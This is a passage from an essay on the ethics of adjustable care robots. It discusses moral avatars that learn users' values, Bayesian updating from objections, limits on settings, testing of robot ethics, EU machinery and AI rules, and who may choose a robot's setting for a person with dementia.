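Even a large survey of older people would show only what residents commonly want, and the woman in the night-time case might want something else. Misselhorn, who rejects balances fixed by ethics experts, proposes a robot that finds out each user's values and acts on them. She calls it a moral avatar, meaning a representation or extension of the user's moral character. It would work in six steps:

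1. Designers start from a list of values. Misselhorn takes hers from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need in order to flourish, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life.
2. Researchers interview people who need care, or hold focus groups with them, to find out what these values mean in their daily routines.
3. The robot shows its user scenarios in which the values conflict. One asks how often and how obtrusively it should intervene if she isn't moving. Another asks whether it should constantly monitor her health and report to a hospital.
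4. From her choices, the robot infers her value profile, a record of which values she holds and how they rank or weigh. It uses the profile to decide new cases.
5. Once the robot is in use, she tells it whether its decisions were right, and it adjusts the profile. This also lets it follow changes in her values.
6. She can override any decision at any time. The robot also monitors itself, reports regularly on whether it is working properly, and switches itself off if it becomes unsafe.

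The robot could use the slider scores from the night-time case to narrow down a resident's setting from a few choices. Suppose her profile is a single weight on autonomy. If she prefers a reminder to a blocked doorway, the weight must be above 0.4. If she also prefers a reminder to being left alone, it must be below 2/3. These two answers determine what the robot will do on such a night, though not the exact weight.

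Suppose a resident would rather have the robot call her daughter than give her a reminder or block the doorway. Preferring the call to the reminder implies a weight below 1/3, but preferring it to blocking the doorway implies a weight above 1/2, so no weight fits both preferences. Asking more questions would not help, because a single weight can't describe what she values. A robot that picked the closest fit would serve her badly. It should at least tell someone that no weight fits her answers.

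Misselhorn gives two reasons for asking each user. People weigh values differently at different stages of life, and young people find it hard to foresee how they will weigh them in old age. Relatives and carers may also be tempted to impose their own moral views, so an avatar might protect a user's autonomy better than they would.

She limits the proposal to people who are not cognitively impaired. A simpler questionnaire would not be enough to include the woman with moderate dementia, because users must be able to imagine a situation they aren't in, judge afterwards whether the robot acted rightly, and notice when to overrule it. The intended users also usually lack the technical skill to set up the system fully on their own, so a relative or technician may be in the room while they answer and could influence their choices.

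One of several objections Misselhorn considers comes from Kant's idea that human dignity rests on choosing and acting on moral principles. Someone who hands moral decisions to a machine seems to give up part of that dignity. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when users can't, and that working through the scenarios exercises their moral capacities. She prefers asking users explicitly to having a robot work out their values by watching them, since collecting the data might itself violate their privacy.

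This reply fits awkwardly with the right to override. If the avatar acts only when its user cannot decide, it acts when she is least able to stop it. She can still correct it the next morning, which helps if a reminder was badly timed, but not if a call has already revealed to her daughter something she wanted to keep private.

Another objection is that a user would have more control if she steered the robot herself. Misselhorn answers that such a robot could not remind the user of a medicine she was about to forget. She concedes that an avatar can misjudge its user and may not be transparent, and she relies on the user's power to correct it. But overruling a decision is different from correcting the profile behind it. A resident could cancel the same call to her daughter ten nights in a row without learning which of her answers led the robot to make it.

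The most basic objection is that autonomy is the wrong guide for care, because care always involves dependence and vulnerability. Misselhorn attributes to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh the view that people who are very keen on their independence misunderstand what matters in care. She finds this patronising towards people who sincerely want to decide for themselves. She adds that nobody should have to use a care robot and that using one must not leave people isolated. This is a good answer for residents who have said they value autonomy, but it does less to justify autonomy as the default for those who have expressed no preference.

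### Learning from praise and objections

Step 5 of the avatar needs a rule for changing the profile when the user reacts. Lindner and colleagues give HERA such a rule. The robot keeps several causal agency models instead of one and assigns each a probability. The models can differ in the utilities they assign. When someone praises or objects to something, the robot updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Lindner and colleagues assume that an objection has a probability of 0.8 if the thing really is bad and 0.2 otherwise, and they reverse these probabilities for praise.

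Suppose a robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the resident dislikes reminders. She objects to one. The new belief is the probability that she dislikes them and objects, divided by the total probability that she objects:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she objects again, the robot repeats the calculation with 0.8 as its starting belief:

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

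After two objections, the robot has gone from complete uncertainty to near certainty. To decide whether it may take an action, it adds up the probabilities of all the models in which a given ethical principle permits that action.

The result depends on the principle as well as on the reactions. In the example that Lindner and colleagues use, a robot doesn't know whether it is good to bake a cake or to kill three people. It first observes someone praising a cake and then someone objecting to a killing. Its belief that it may bake the cake changes like this:

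| Principle | At the start | After praise for the cake | After the objection to killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pareto | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Praise for the cake doesn't change the utilitarian result. If killing were good, it would be worth more than a cake, so a utilitarian robot may bake only if killing is bad, and the praise provides no information about that. A utilitarian care robot could have the same difficulty. If a resident thanks it for a reminder, it still has to find out how much she would mind a blocked doorway before it can choose between the two.

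In this example, the robot learns only whether something is good or bad, because each model has fixed utilities. A resident may dislike reminders and still prefer them to a broken hip. To learn how she weighs the two, the robot would need many more models with different utilities, and reactions from her that helped it tell the models apart.

The update rule also gives everyone's reactions the same weight. If the mother objects to a reminder and her daughter later praises the robot for giving it, the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5. A robot meant to learn the mother's values should not let her daughter's approval cancel her objection, so it would have to identify the speaker and decide whose reaction counts.

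### When an objection means something else

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 rest on the assumption that a resident who objects to a reminder usually does so because she dislikes reminders. She may have another reason. Suppose her hip hurts on half the nights, and on those nights the probability that she objects to anything the robot says is 0.8, whether or not she minds reminders. On other nights the original figures apply.

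If she doesn't mind reminders, the chance that she objects to one is now the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5. A single objection should raise the robot's estimate of the probability that she minds reminders from 0.5 to only 0.62. A second objection on the same night should raise it to 0.65, since one painful hip could explain both. A robot that leaves pain out of its model would reach 0.94 after the same two objections.

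Confusion can have the same effect. At three in the morning, the woman in the night-time case may shout at the robot because she mistakes its voice for an intruder's. If the robot infers that she dislikes reminders and stops giving them, its setting has moved towards autonomy for a reason unrelated to what she wants. The same can happen on nights when her hip hurts, and she may need the frame most on those nights.

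The robot can also wrongly conclude that a resident doesn't mind reminders. If it counts an evening without complaints as praise, a single such evening lowers its estimated probability that she dislikes them from 0.5 to 0.2. It could not tell a resident who has given up complaining from one who is content.

Such mistakes may also last. Once the robot has stopped giving reminders, she has nothing to object to or thank it for, so its belief stays at 0.94. The robot could avoid this by treating her reactions at night as a reason to ask her a question at breakfast, when she may be free of pain and able to think about her answer. Asking her is closer to Misselhorn's scenarios than to silent learning, and it works only if the resident can connect the question with what happened in the night.

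Experienced staff have other ways of telling what a refusal means. A therapist interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* described judging whether a reluctant resident was still undecided, so that another sentence or two might help, or whether there was no chance. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. Caregivers in the study had learned over time which approach worked for which resident. Much of that knowledge was implicit, so a designer could not easily collect it and program it into a robot.

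A robot could itself look for signs of pain or confusion in the resident's face, voice or walk, but it would then have to record more about her. Draper and Sorell think residents should control who can see what a robot records, and that nurses should get patients' consent before using it to check whether they are telling the truth. A value profile needs at least as much protection as a log of missed tablets, since it could reveal that a woman ranks her privacy above her daughter's company. The extra monitoring might also bother the resident more than the reminders did.

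## Fixing the limits of adjustment and testing the settings

A robot that misinterprets a resident's objections can drift to a setting she never wanted, and anyone with access to the controls can choose such a setting in seconds. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, warned of the second danger in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). A user or a support engineer might, by mistake or on purpose, choose settings that take the robot outside an "ethical envelope". The risk depends largely on how the maker stores the rules, and Winfield imagines a script that users could open and edit. His remedy is for the maker to build the ethics in permanently, with no settings that users or engineers could change.

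He also warns that an unscrupulous manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable users, and that hackers could alter the rules of a whole fleet of machines. He considers hacking the most serious risk, and building the ethics in permanently does not prevent it.

### The experiments behind the warning

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had two small humanoid robots play a guessing game. One stood in for a human and walked to one of two spots on the floor, only one of which earned a reward. The other, its assistant, received the right answer at the start of each round. The assistant predicted where the "human" was heading and scored the likely result of each of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot.

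Changing a single line of code produced three different assistants:

| What the assistant maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| The human's result | Pointed to the right spot if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Its own result | Walked to the right spot itself, whatever the human did |
| The opposite of the human's result | Pointed to the wrong spot if the human was heading for the right one |

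Creating the third version required adding only a minus sign. Helping someone and harming her require the same knowledge of what she wants, so Vanderelst and Winfield argue that work on ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse without supporting governance and legislation. In their view, robots are tools, and people are always responsible for how they behave.

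The experiments are good evidence that a tiny edit can reverse a robot's behaviour, but weaker evidence against user settings. The researchers changed the program itself, whereas a slider that runs from 0 to 1 can't give the resident's safety a negative weight. With an editable script, however, someone could enter a weight of 1.2 for autonomy. Safety would then get −0.2, and the robot would pick the more dangerous of two actions that respected the resident's autonomy equally. A manufacturer can prevent this by rejecting values outside the slider's range. Removing the settings would also prevent it, but every resident would then get the manufacturer's balance between autonomy and safety.

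Winfield suggests protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot check them with a secure server. In his article, a robot that failed the check would carry on without explicit ethics, while in the paper it would shut down. With either design, the woman who walks at night without her frame could lose both the reminder and the call to her daughter if the internet connection broke. A care robot should probably fall back on a default setting stored inside it instead.

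### The argument over ethics settings in cars

People had already had this argument about self-driving cars. In *Here's a terrible idea*, Lin (2014) objected to a dial that would let a buyer set a car to value his life above all others, treat all lives alike or keep his legal costs down. Lin argued that a manufacturer who offers the dial to avoid blame for unavoidable crashes merely passes the responsibility to the customer. An injury may even count as premeditated if the customer foresaw that his setting would cause it.

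Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explored the legal side of such a dial in *The Ethical Knob* and viewed it more favourably. Their knob has altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes. They argue that many people may refuse to use cars that must treat everyone alike, and that manufacturers left to choose would favour passengers because passengers buy the cars. The law may also excuse a passenger who acts to save his own life, while a programmer who is in no danger might not have that defence.

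A continuous version of the knob gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of dying and chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves.

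With the knob at 0.95, however, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk, because 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.95 × 0.1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They want each legal system to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger.

However, capping the knob would not guarantee that the car swerves. With x capped at 0.9, the car in this example would swerve, because swerving scores 0.09 and hitting the pedestrian scores 0.10. But if the passenger's risk rose from 10% to 12%, swerving would score 0.108 and the car would hit the pedestrian.

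Part of this debate also applies to care robots. The passenger sets the knob before any accident, so Contissa and colleagues see no difference between letting the car stay on course and making it swerve. Similarly, a daughter who sets the robot to leave her mother alone has made a decision, even though the robot then does nothing. The manufacturer's liability seems to apply here too, since a manufacturer that offers a dangerous setting helps cause any harm that results.

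The worry about selfishness mostly does not apply to care robots. An egoistic passenger shifts danger onto a stranger who had no say, whereas a resident with capacity who favours her own autonomy takes most of the danger herself. Lin's objection is weaker here because the person who takes on the responsibility is also the one at risk. It is stronger if the daughter chooses, since her mother then bears the consequences, much as the pedestrian does. The daughter also couldn't use the passenger's legal defence if she is in another house and in no danger. A few risks in care do fall on other people, such as the neighbours of a resident who leaves the gas on, and a limit on the robot's settings for those risks would resemble a limit for cars.

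### How a limit changes the setting

The permitted range is the set of settings that users may choose from, and the maker locks everything outside it. Suppose the maker forbids the robot to block the woman's way, perhaps because the law on restraint rules it out. The totals for the other actions stay the same. If w is the weight on autonomy, they are 4w − 2 for leaving her alone, w for reminding her and 1 − 2w for calling her daughter. The robot now calls her daughter if 1 − 2w > w, which means w < 1/3. It still leaves her alone if w is above 2/3, and it reminds her if w is between 1/3 and 2/3.

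| Weight on autonomy | Leave | Remind | Call | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Call |
| 0.32 | −0.72 | 0.32 | 0.36 | Call |
| 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Remind |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Remind |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.40 | Leave |

When the robot could still block the doorway, no weight led it to make the call. With the limit in place, some weights do. Between 1/3 and 0.4, however, the robot used to block the woman's way and now only reminds her, without making the call. If the maker introduced the limit in a software update, a daughter who had chosen 0.35 would lose the strongest protection without touching the slider. The maker should tell her about the change and ask her to choose again.

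Forbidding the robot to block the doorway is more reliable than preventing the slider from going below 0.41. The slider limit works on an ordinary night, although the robot would never call the daughter. But a wet floor lowers the safety score of the reminder from 0 to −1. At 0.45, reminding then totals −0.10, calling 0.10 and blocking 0.20, so the robot blocks her way at a setting the maker thought was harmless. A cap on the ethical knob has the same weakness, because it does not determine what the car does.

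The range can also have a limit at the other end. Most participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups would have let Louis delay his fall alert but not turn it off.

### Testing a setting before anyone lives with it

A tester can begin by sweeping the setting through its whole range and listing the action the robot chooses at each point. In the limited version of the night-time case, the actions are call, remind and leave, in that order. The steps must be small enough to catch actions chosen only within a narrow range. In the variant where the daughter lived next door and her call had a safety score of 1.5, the robot called her only between 1/3 and 3/7, so a sweep in steps of 0.25 would have missed the call. For a weighted sum, the tester can instead calculate the exact settings at which the robot's choice changes.

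The sweep needs repeating with some actions unavailable, because the daughter's phone may be off. Dennis and Fisher describe such a check on an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its principles ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, the aircraft and property. They checked its choice for every combination of four landing plans and confirmed, for example, that it chose a public road only if no empty field was available.

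Next, the tester checks that giving safety more weight never makes the robot choose a less safe action. A weighted sum with fixed scores always passes, so a failure would point to a programming error, such as a stray minus sign. The design with a minimum safety score can fail because no action meets a minimum above 2. If the fallback is to do nothing, the robot will leave the woman alone when her family sets the minimum that high.

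Varying the danger while keeping the weight fixed is also a useful test. At a weight of 0.6, with blocking forbidden, the robot reminds her on a dry floor because reminding totals 0.6 and leaving her alone totals 0.4. On the wet floor, reminding falls to 0.2 while leaving her alone stays at 0.4, so the increased danger makes the robot say nothing. The fault is in the scale, which stops at −2, so leaving her alone cannot score any lower. If the designer lowers that score to −3, leaving her alone totals 0 and the robot reminds her again.

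The same lists show jumps and unreachable options. Forbidding the blocking option removes both faults from the original slider when the floor is dry. When the floor is wet, with leaving still at −2, the robot calls if the weight is below 0.5 and leaves her alone if it is above 0.5. The reminder is no longer the best choice at any weight. A designer may accept an unreachable option, but then the maker shouldn't tell families that the robot offers it.

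Robots that follow written rules need a check for conflicts. For example, two of the curtain rules for Townsend and colleagues' dressing robot, taken on their own, give opposite instructions when the robot is about to dress a highly distressed woman on the ground floor who wants the curtains open. A person could check all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no conditions by hand, but twenty conditions produce more than a million combinations.

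Computers can search that many. Dennis and Fisher use model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a model of the system and tests whether a stated property always holds. In one of their examples, a robot could step in when a human walked towards danger, and Asimov's fictional laws of robotics served as a stand-in code of ethics. The checker tried every way in which two or three possible tasks could compare under each law. For instance, it confirmed that the robot broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. This showed that the program followed its ranking of the laws correctly but, as Dennis and Fisher point out, not that anyone affected by the robot would want that ranking.

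The last test checks whether people can use the robot's explanation of its setting to predict its behavior. Someone who had no part in the design reads or hears the explanation, then predicts what the robot will do on a wet floor or after a small move of the slider. Asking for predictions is better than asking whether the tester understands, since people often say yes even when they don't. "I put safety first" would probably fail this test, because it could mean that the robot will call someone or block the door. "I will remind you about your frame, and I won't call your daughter unless you fall" is specific enough to predict from. For a robot meant for people with dementia, some of the testers should have dementia.

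### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher give an example of a specification that looks reasonable but fails. They modelled a smart home in Juno, their version of HERA, using the principle of double effect. There is a fire at night, and the home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can see only when the lights are on or it is daytime. If they can see and the home attempts an evacuation, they leave, which makes them safe. Their safety has a utility of 10, and turning on the lights has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity.

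| Option | Total utility | Why double effect forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and evacuation | 9 | Something bad, the lights being on, is a means to something good |
| Evacuation only | 0 | Nobody can see to leave, so nothing good results |
| Lights only | −1 | The result is bad overall |
| Neither | 0 | Nothing good results |

In a fire at night, the home has no permitted option, so it doesn't evacuate anyone. Without the lights, people could not see, leave or reach safety, so the lights are a but-for cause of the rescue. The principle therefore forbids turning them on, however little the electricity costs. By day people can see without the lights, so the problem doesn't arise, and a tester who tried only a daytime fire would miss it.

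The Juno researchers couldn't agree on how to solve the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then become a side effect, and the lights would no longer be a bad means.

That repair needs testing too, because double effect also requires the agent to intend something good. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, the home intends the people to leave, but the model does not list their safety as an intention and assigns no utility to leaving. If missing values count as zero, the home intends nothing good, and the principle still forbids the evacuation. Adding safety to the intended consequences would solve this.

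A care robot could easily have the same fault. Suppose the woman dislikes bright light at night, and someone records that as −1. The robot could turn on the lamp so that she can see her frame, but it would then be using something bad as a means to prevent a fall. The principle of double effect forbids this, so the robot would leave her in the dark, although she would surely accept a moment's glare to avoid a broken hip.

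The example also counts against relying on users' approval. Some researchers argue that a system is correct if its users have approved an explicit statement of their values. Dennis and Fisher reply that this model looked simple and that many people without training in such logic would have approved it. They recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the home evacuates in every fire, by day or night. If a system learns its users' values over time, it could repeat these checks after each change and flag preferences that seem contrary to "standard ethics". If a resident accepts more risk than most people, such a flag should prompt a conversation with her without changing her setting.

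### Product-safety duties in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains something close to a permitted range, but it does not apply until 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a German guide, explains that manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive until then, with no transition period in which to choose between the two. Shops may keep selling products that lawfully reached the market before the change.

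A wheeled robot with an arm fits the regulation's definition of machinery, which requires a drive system and at least one moving part. But the regulation excludes some household appliances and information technology equipment that other EU laws cover, so the maker of a home robot would first have to find out which rules apply. If the Machinery Regulation does, five of its requirements bear on adjustable behaviour:

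- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Anyone who adjusts the machine counts as an operator, so this includes a daughter with a slider.
- The design must allow for misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour.
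- If different operating modes need different protective measures, the machine needs a selector that locks in each position. The maker may instead restrict some functions to certain operators, which a passcode might achieve.
- The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration.
- Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour evolves must tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.

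The regulation also requires some machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but only to prove compliance to national authorities, so a family could not count on seeing the data. If a robot uses machine learning to perform a safety function, it must go through a specific conformity assessment procedure. This requirement might apply to a robot that uses a resident's objections to learn when to step in.

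These duties protect safety more clearly than autonomy, because the European Union defines a hazard here as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Blocking a doorway is a hazard if the woman might hurt herself squeezing past, but losing her freedom to walk about is not obviously one. It is also unclear whether a setting that leaves her alone creates a hazardous situation, since the danger comes from her walking rather than the machine. That may depend on whether the maker presents fall prevention as one of the robot's safety functions.

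The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the five requirements above |
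| From 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists |
| From 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain other products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Other parts of the AI Act apply sooner. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and its transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026.

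Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the wait until 2028 because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as bias and data governance. The criticism is fair, although the regulation's rules on settings and on machines that learn will cover part of the gap from January.

ISO 13482:2014 is the current international safety standard for personal care robots. A revision was awaiting approval in June 2026 and will widen the title to service robots, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. ISO's summary of the revision mentions physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety functions, but not settings that trade safety against a resident's autonomy.

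## Who may choose the setting for a person with dementia

A manufacturer can lock the most dangerous settings, but someone still has to choose among the rest for the woman who walks at night without her frame. She might choose for herself, either now or through instructions she gave before her dementia advanced. Otherwise the choice could fall to a relative, a surrogate with legal powers, care staff, the manufacturer, or a court or regulator. Some of these people end up choosing without anyone having decided that they should. For example, a daughter who sets up the robot may pick a setting herself or leave the manufacturer's default in place.

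### The resident now

Misselhorn excludes people with cognitive impairment from her moral avatar proposal, but in England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has the capacity to choose until someone shows otherwise. Anyone who wants to decide for another person must first take all practicable steps to help that person decide, and an unwise choice doesn't prove a lack of capacity. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough.

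Her choice at breakfast can therefore be valid even if she doesn't remember the setting at three in the morning. She would have to understand that a robot which only reminds her can't stop a fall, and that a bad fall could put her in hospital, but not what a weight of 0.6 on autonomy means. If her daughter shows her a slider and she doesn't understand it, that may be because the slider is confusing. It would be fairer to ask whether she wants the robot to ring her daughter when she gets up without her walking frame.

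The person with dementia has a strong claim to choose the setting because she is the one who gets the bruises and finds the doorway blocked. People with dementia also lose some abilities before others. In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, a paper on the risks of personalising robots for dementia care, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) point out that people who can't carry out all their decisions can often still express what they want. They call the ability to carry out decisions "agent autonomy" and the ability to express what one wants "choice autonomy".

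Yet they also think it infeasible, and possibly harmful, to give someone with dementia full control of a robot. A robot that needs the user's approval before it acts can't help a woman who climbs on a rickety chair to reach a cupboard, or one who has forgotten that she needs a walking frame.

This is a good objection to letting her decide everything in the moment, but she can still choose in advance. Many people with dementia become more confused and anxious later in the day, so the morning is the better time to ask. Her reactions at night should also matter. Kubota and colleagues report general agreement that people with dementia may withdraw consent at any time, in words or by showing distress. A robot could respect that by moving out of the doorway when she pushes at it. Treating the same push as an instruction to stop watching for falls would be much riskier, because she may have objected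 only to the obstruction.

### The resident through earlier instructions

Instructions that a person gave before her dementia advanced have an advantage, because she could still weigh a fall against years of being watched when she gave them. Kubota and colleagues list such instructions as one of three routes to consent, along with her current consent and a third party's consent. They cite a suggestion that combining all three may protect her autonomy better.

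In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of letting a person's earlier wishes prevail. He argued that people care about the shape of their whole life as well as about pleasant experiences, and that this interest survives the loss of capacity. In his view, if a woman had always hated the idea of anyone guarding her, a robot that guards her now would damage the life she had tried to lead, even if she no longer minds. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the woman with dementia now has interests that her earlier self could not fully imagine and should not be able to overrule.

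A robot makes Dresser's objection stronger, because few people now in their eighties could have foreseen one at their bedroom door. An instruction such as "Ring my daughter" also means something different once the daughter has moved abroad. But a person's earlier and present wishes don't always conflict. If she once wrote that the robot must never block her way, and she pushes at it tonight, nobody has to choose between the two. Her wishes do conflict if she told it to block her way even when she protests, as someone who had once lain on the floor for hours might sensibly do. That instruction seems a fair reason to call her daughter, who can come and judge, but a much weaker reason to let a machine hold her back.

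English law gives such instructions limited force. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance decision binds others only if it refuses a specified treatment, and a robot's behaviour in a bedroom will rarely count as treatment. Whoever decides for her must still consider any relevant written statement she made while she had capacity.

### Three standards for deciding on her behalf

One standard is to choose the setting the person would have chosen if she could still decide. Lawyers call this substituted judgment. It can be applied only if there is someone who knew her well or a record of what she thought.

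Another standard is the best interests of the person with dementia. Under the Mental Capacity Act, this means more than keeping her safe, though people sometimes equate the two. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether she is likely to regain capacity, her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. They must also encourage her to take part as far as she can and, if practicable and appropriate, consult the people who care for her. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. The Act doesn't say how much weight to give each of these, so a cautious decision-maker has considerable freedom to put safety first.

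The United Nations favours supporting the person's own will and preferences. Article 12 of its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must ensure that this support is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, lasts for the shortest time possible and is regularly and independently reviewed.

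The committee that monitors the convention went further in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), telling states to replace systems in which one person decides for another with systems that help people make their own decisions. If nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, decisions must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests. The comment doesn't bind states, and some read Article 12 less strictly. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention but has not made it part of domestic law.

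Ireland has moved closest to the committee's position. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023, leaves best interests out of its guiding principles. Anyone who intervenes must, as far as practicable, give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences. The Act provides three levels of help. A decision-making assistant helps her understand information and express her own decision. A co-decision-maker makes the decision jointly with her. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a decision-making representative to decide for her. Co-decision-making would suit a robot with adjustable priorities rather well, since mother and daughter would both have to agree before the setting changed.

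The standards can lead to different actions on the same night, depending on what people know about her:

| What people know about her | What she would have chosen | Best interests | Will and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always said she would rather fall than have someone watch her. Tonight she is calm. | Leave her alone, or remind her | Remind her | Light her way and bring the frame |
| She always dreaded falling. Tonight she pushes at the robot. | Call her daughter, perhaps block her way | Call her daughter; block only if serious harm is likely and nothing gentler works | Move aside and call someone who can find out what she wants |
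| Nobody knows what she used to think. Tonight she seems frightened. | No answer | Call her daughter | Find out what is frightening her |

The last column adds an action the robot didn't originally have. She probably didn't get up just to walk without a frame. If she wants the toilet, a lamp and a frame within reach would help her get there, and the conflict between autonomy and safety largely disappears. A designer who thinks only about ranking the four existing actions could easily miss this.

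But support has limits too. If she heads for the street in her nightdress because she believes her children are waiting outside their school, her will, taken literally, is to go out. A better interpretation is that she wants to know her children are safe, and hearing her daughter's voice on the telephone might reassure her. But a relative who thinks she should stay in bed can describe almost anything as the best interpretation of what she wants. The relative is then in effect applying a best-interests standard without the statutory checklist.

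### A relative

The daughter knows things an assessor couldn't learn in an afternoon, such as whether her mother climbed ladders at 75 or has feared falling since her own mother broke a hip. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, treats this knowledge as more than evidence. On a relational view, people form their values among others and can't fully explain their decisions without them. Those close to a person with dementia can therefore help preserve her autonomy when she can no longer express it alone.

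Kropf asks those who decide for a person with dementia to help establish her wishes, to base the decision on who she used to be rather than on their own interests, and to take responsibility for justifying it. Authority is then shared between the mother, who contributes whatever she can still express, and the daughter, who contributes what she remembers. Having access to the slider or the app's password does not settle the matter. Kropf limits the discussion of robots to early dementia, when people can still mostly communicate, so it may not fully apply to the woman in the night-time case.

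A daughter who chooses the robot's setting for her parent may be influenced by her own need for sleep. Kubota and colleagues begin with a caregiver who is overburdened, stressed, elderly and unwell, and put the number of informal dementia caregivers in the United States at over 16 million. They warn that caregivers' values may differ from those of the person they look after, especially about autonomy. A caregiver may install cameras to check for wandering, or may want a robot to persuade the person to bathe or prevent them from going out alone.

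One caregiver told Kubota and colleagues about a woman with diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted only popsicles, more than ten a day. The popsicles gave her joy but upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Caregivers in the study suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her. The researchers accept that this could relieve an overwhelmed caregiver, but recognise that it conflicts with the woman's autonomy.

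A robot that refuses on someone's behalf also removes a limit on how often the person with dementia is refused. If a daughter has to get out of bed and stand in the doorway to stop her parent, she will do it only when she is really worried. If the robot does it for her, she can refuse every night without any effort.

*Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports on focus groups that discussed Louis, who falls often and plays online poker. Some professional carers suspected that relatives would stop the poker to protect their inheritance. Some of the older people were more sympathetic to the relatives, since children have to "pick up the pieces" if a parent runs up debts. Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests deserve some weight and can occasionally prevail, for example when an older person's gambling could leave a relative with debts.

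The daughter's sleep also matters on this view, particularly if exhaustion would force her to stop caring for her mother at home. But her need for sleep is a better reason to send the night-time call to somebody else than to block the doorway. A robot that stops her mother from walking also restricts autonomy more than one that refuses to deal a hand of poker.

It isn't even clear which relative should decide. The groups often thought that Louis's sons should deal with him rather than his daughters-in-law, even though the daughters-in-law did much of the caring. Some participants reasoned that sons could lift him more easily after a fall, that he might be less embarrassed if he was undressed, and that he would listen to them. Others simply thought that blood relatives should decide. This is a poor way to find the person who knows Louis's wishes, since whoever brings his meals and does his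 laundry may know him better. An app that gives control to one primary contact also puts one relative in charge, usually without anyone discussing who it should be.

Being close to someone doesn't guarantee an accurate idea of what they want either. *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) lists the same groups as 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 38 professional carers. Both kinds of carer tended to assume that older people dislike new technology and might not want a robot. The older people had some misgivings but weren't reluctant to accept one. Nobody in the study had to predict their own parent's answers, so it shows a common prejudice but doesn't measure how well people know their parents.

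Relatives may still choose the setting, which makes Kropf's last requirement the most useful one, because a daughter who has to explain her choice to someone else can't easily justify it by her own convenience. "Mum was always terrified of falling" is a reason another relative could check or dispute. "I can't keep getting up" is an honest reason too, but it calls for more help at night rather than a different setting.

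### A surrogate with legal powers

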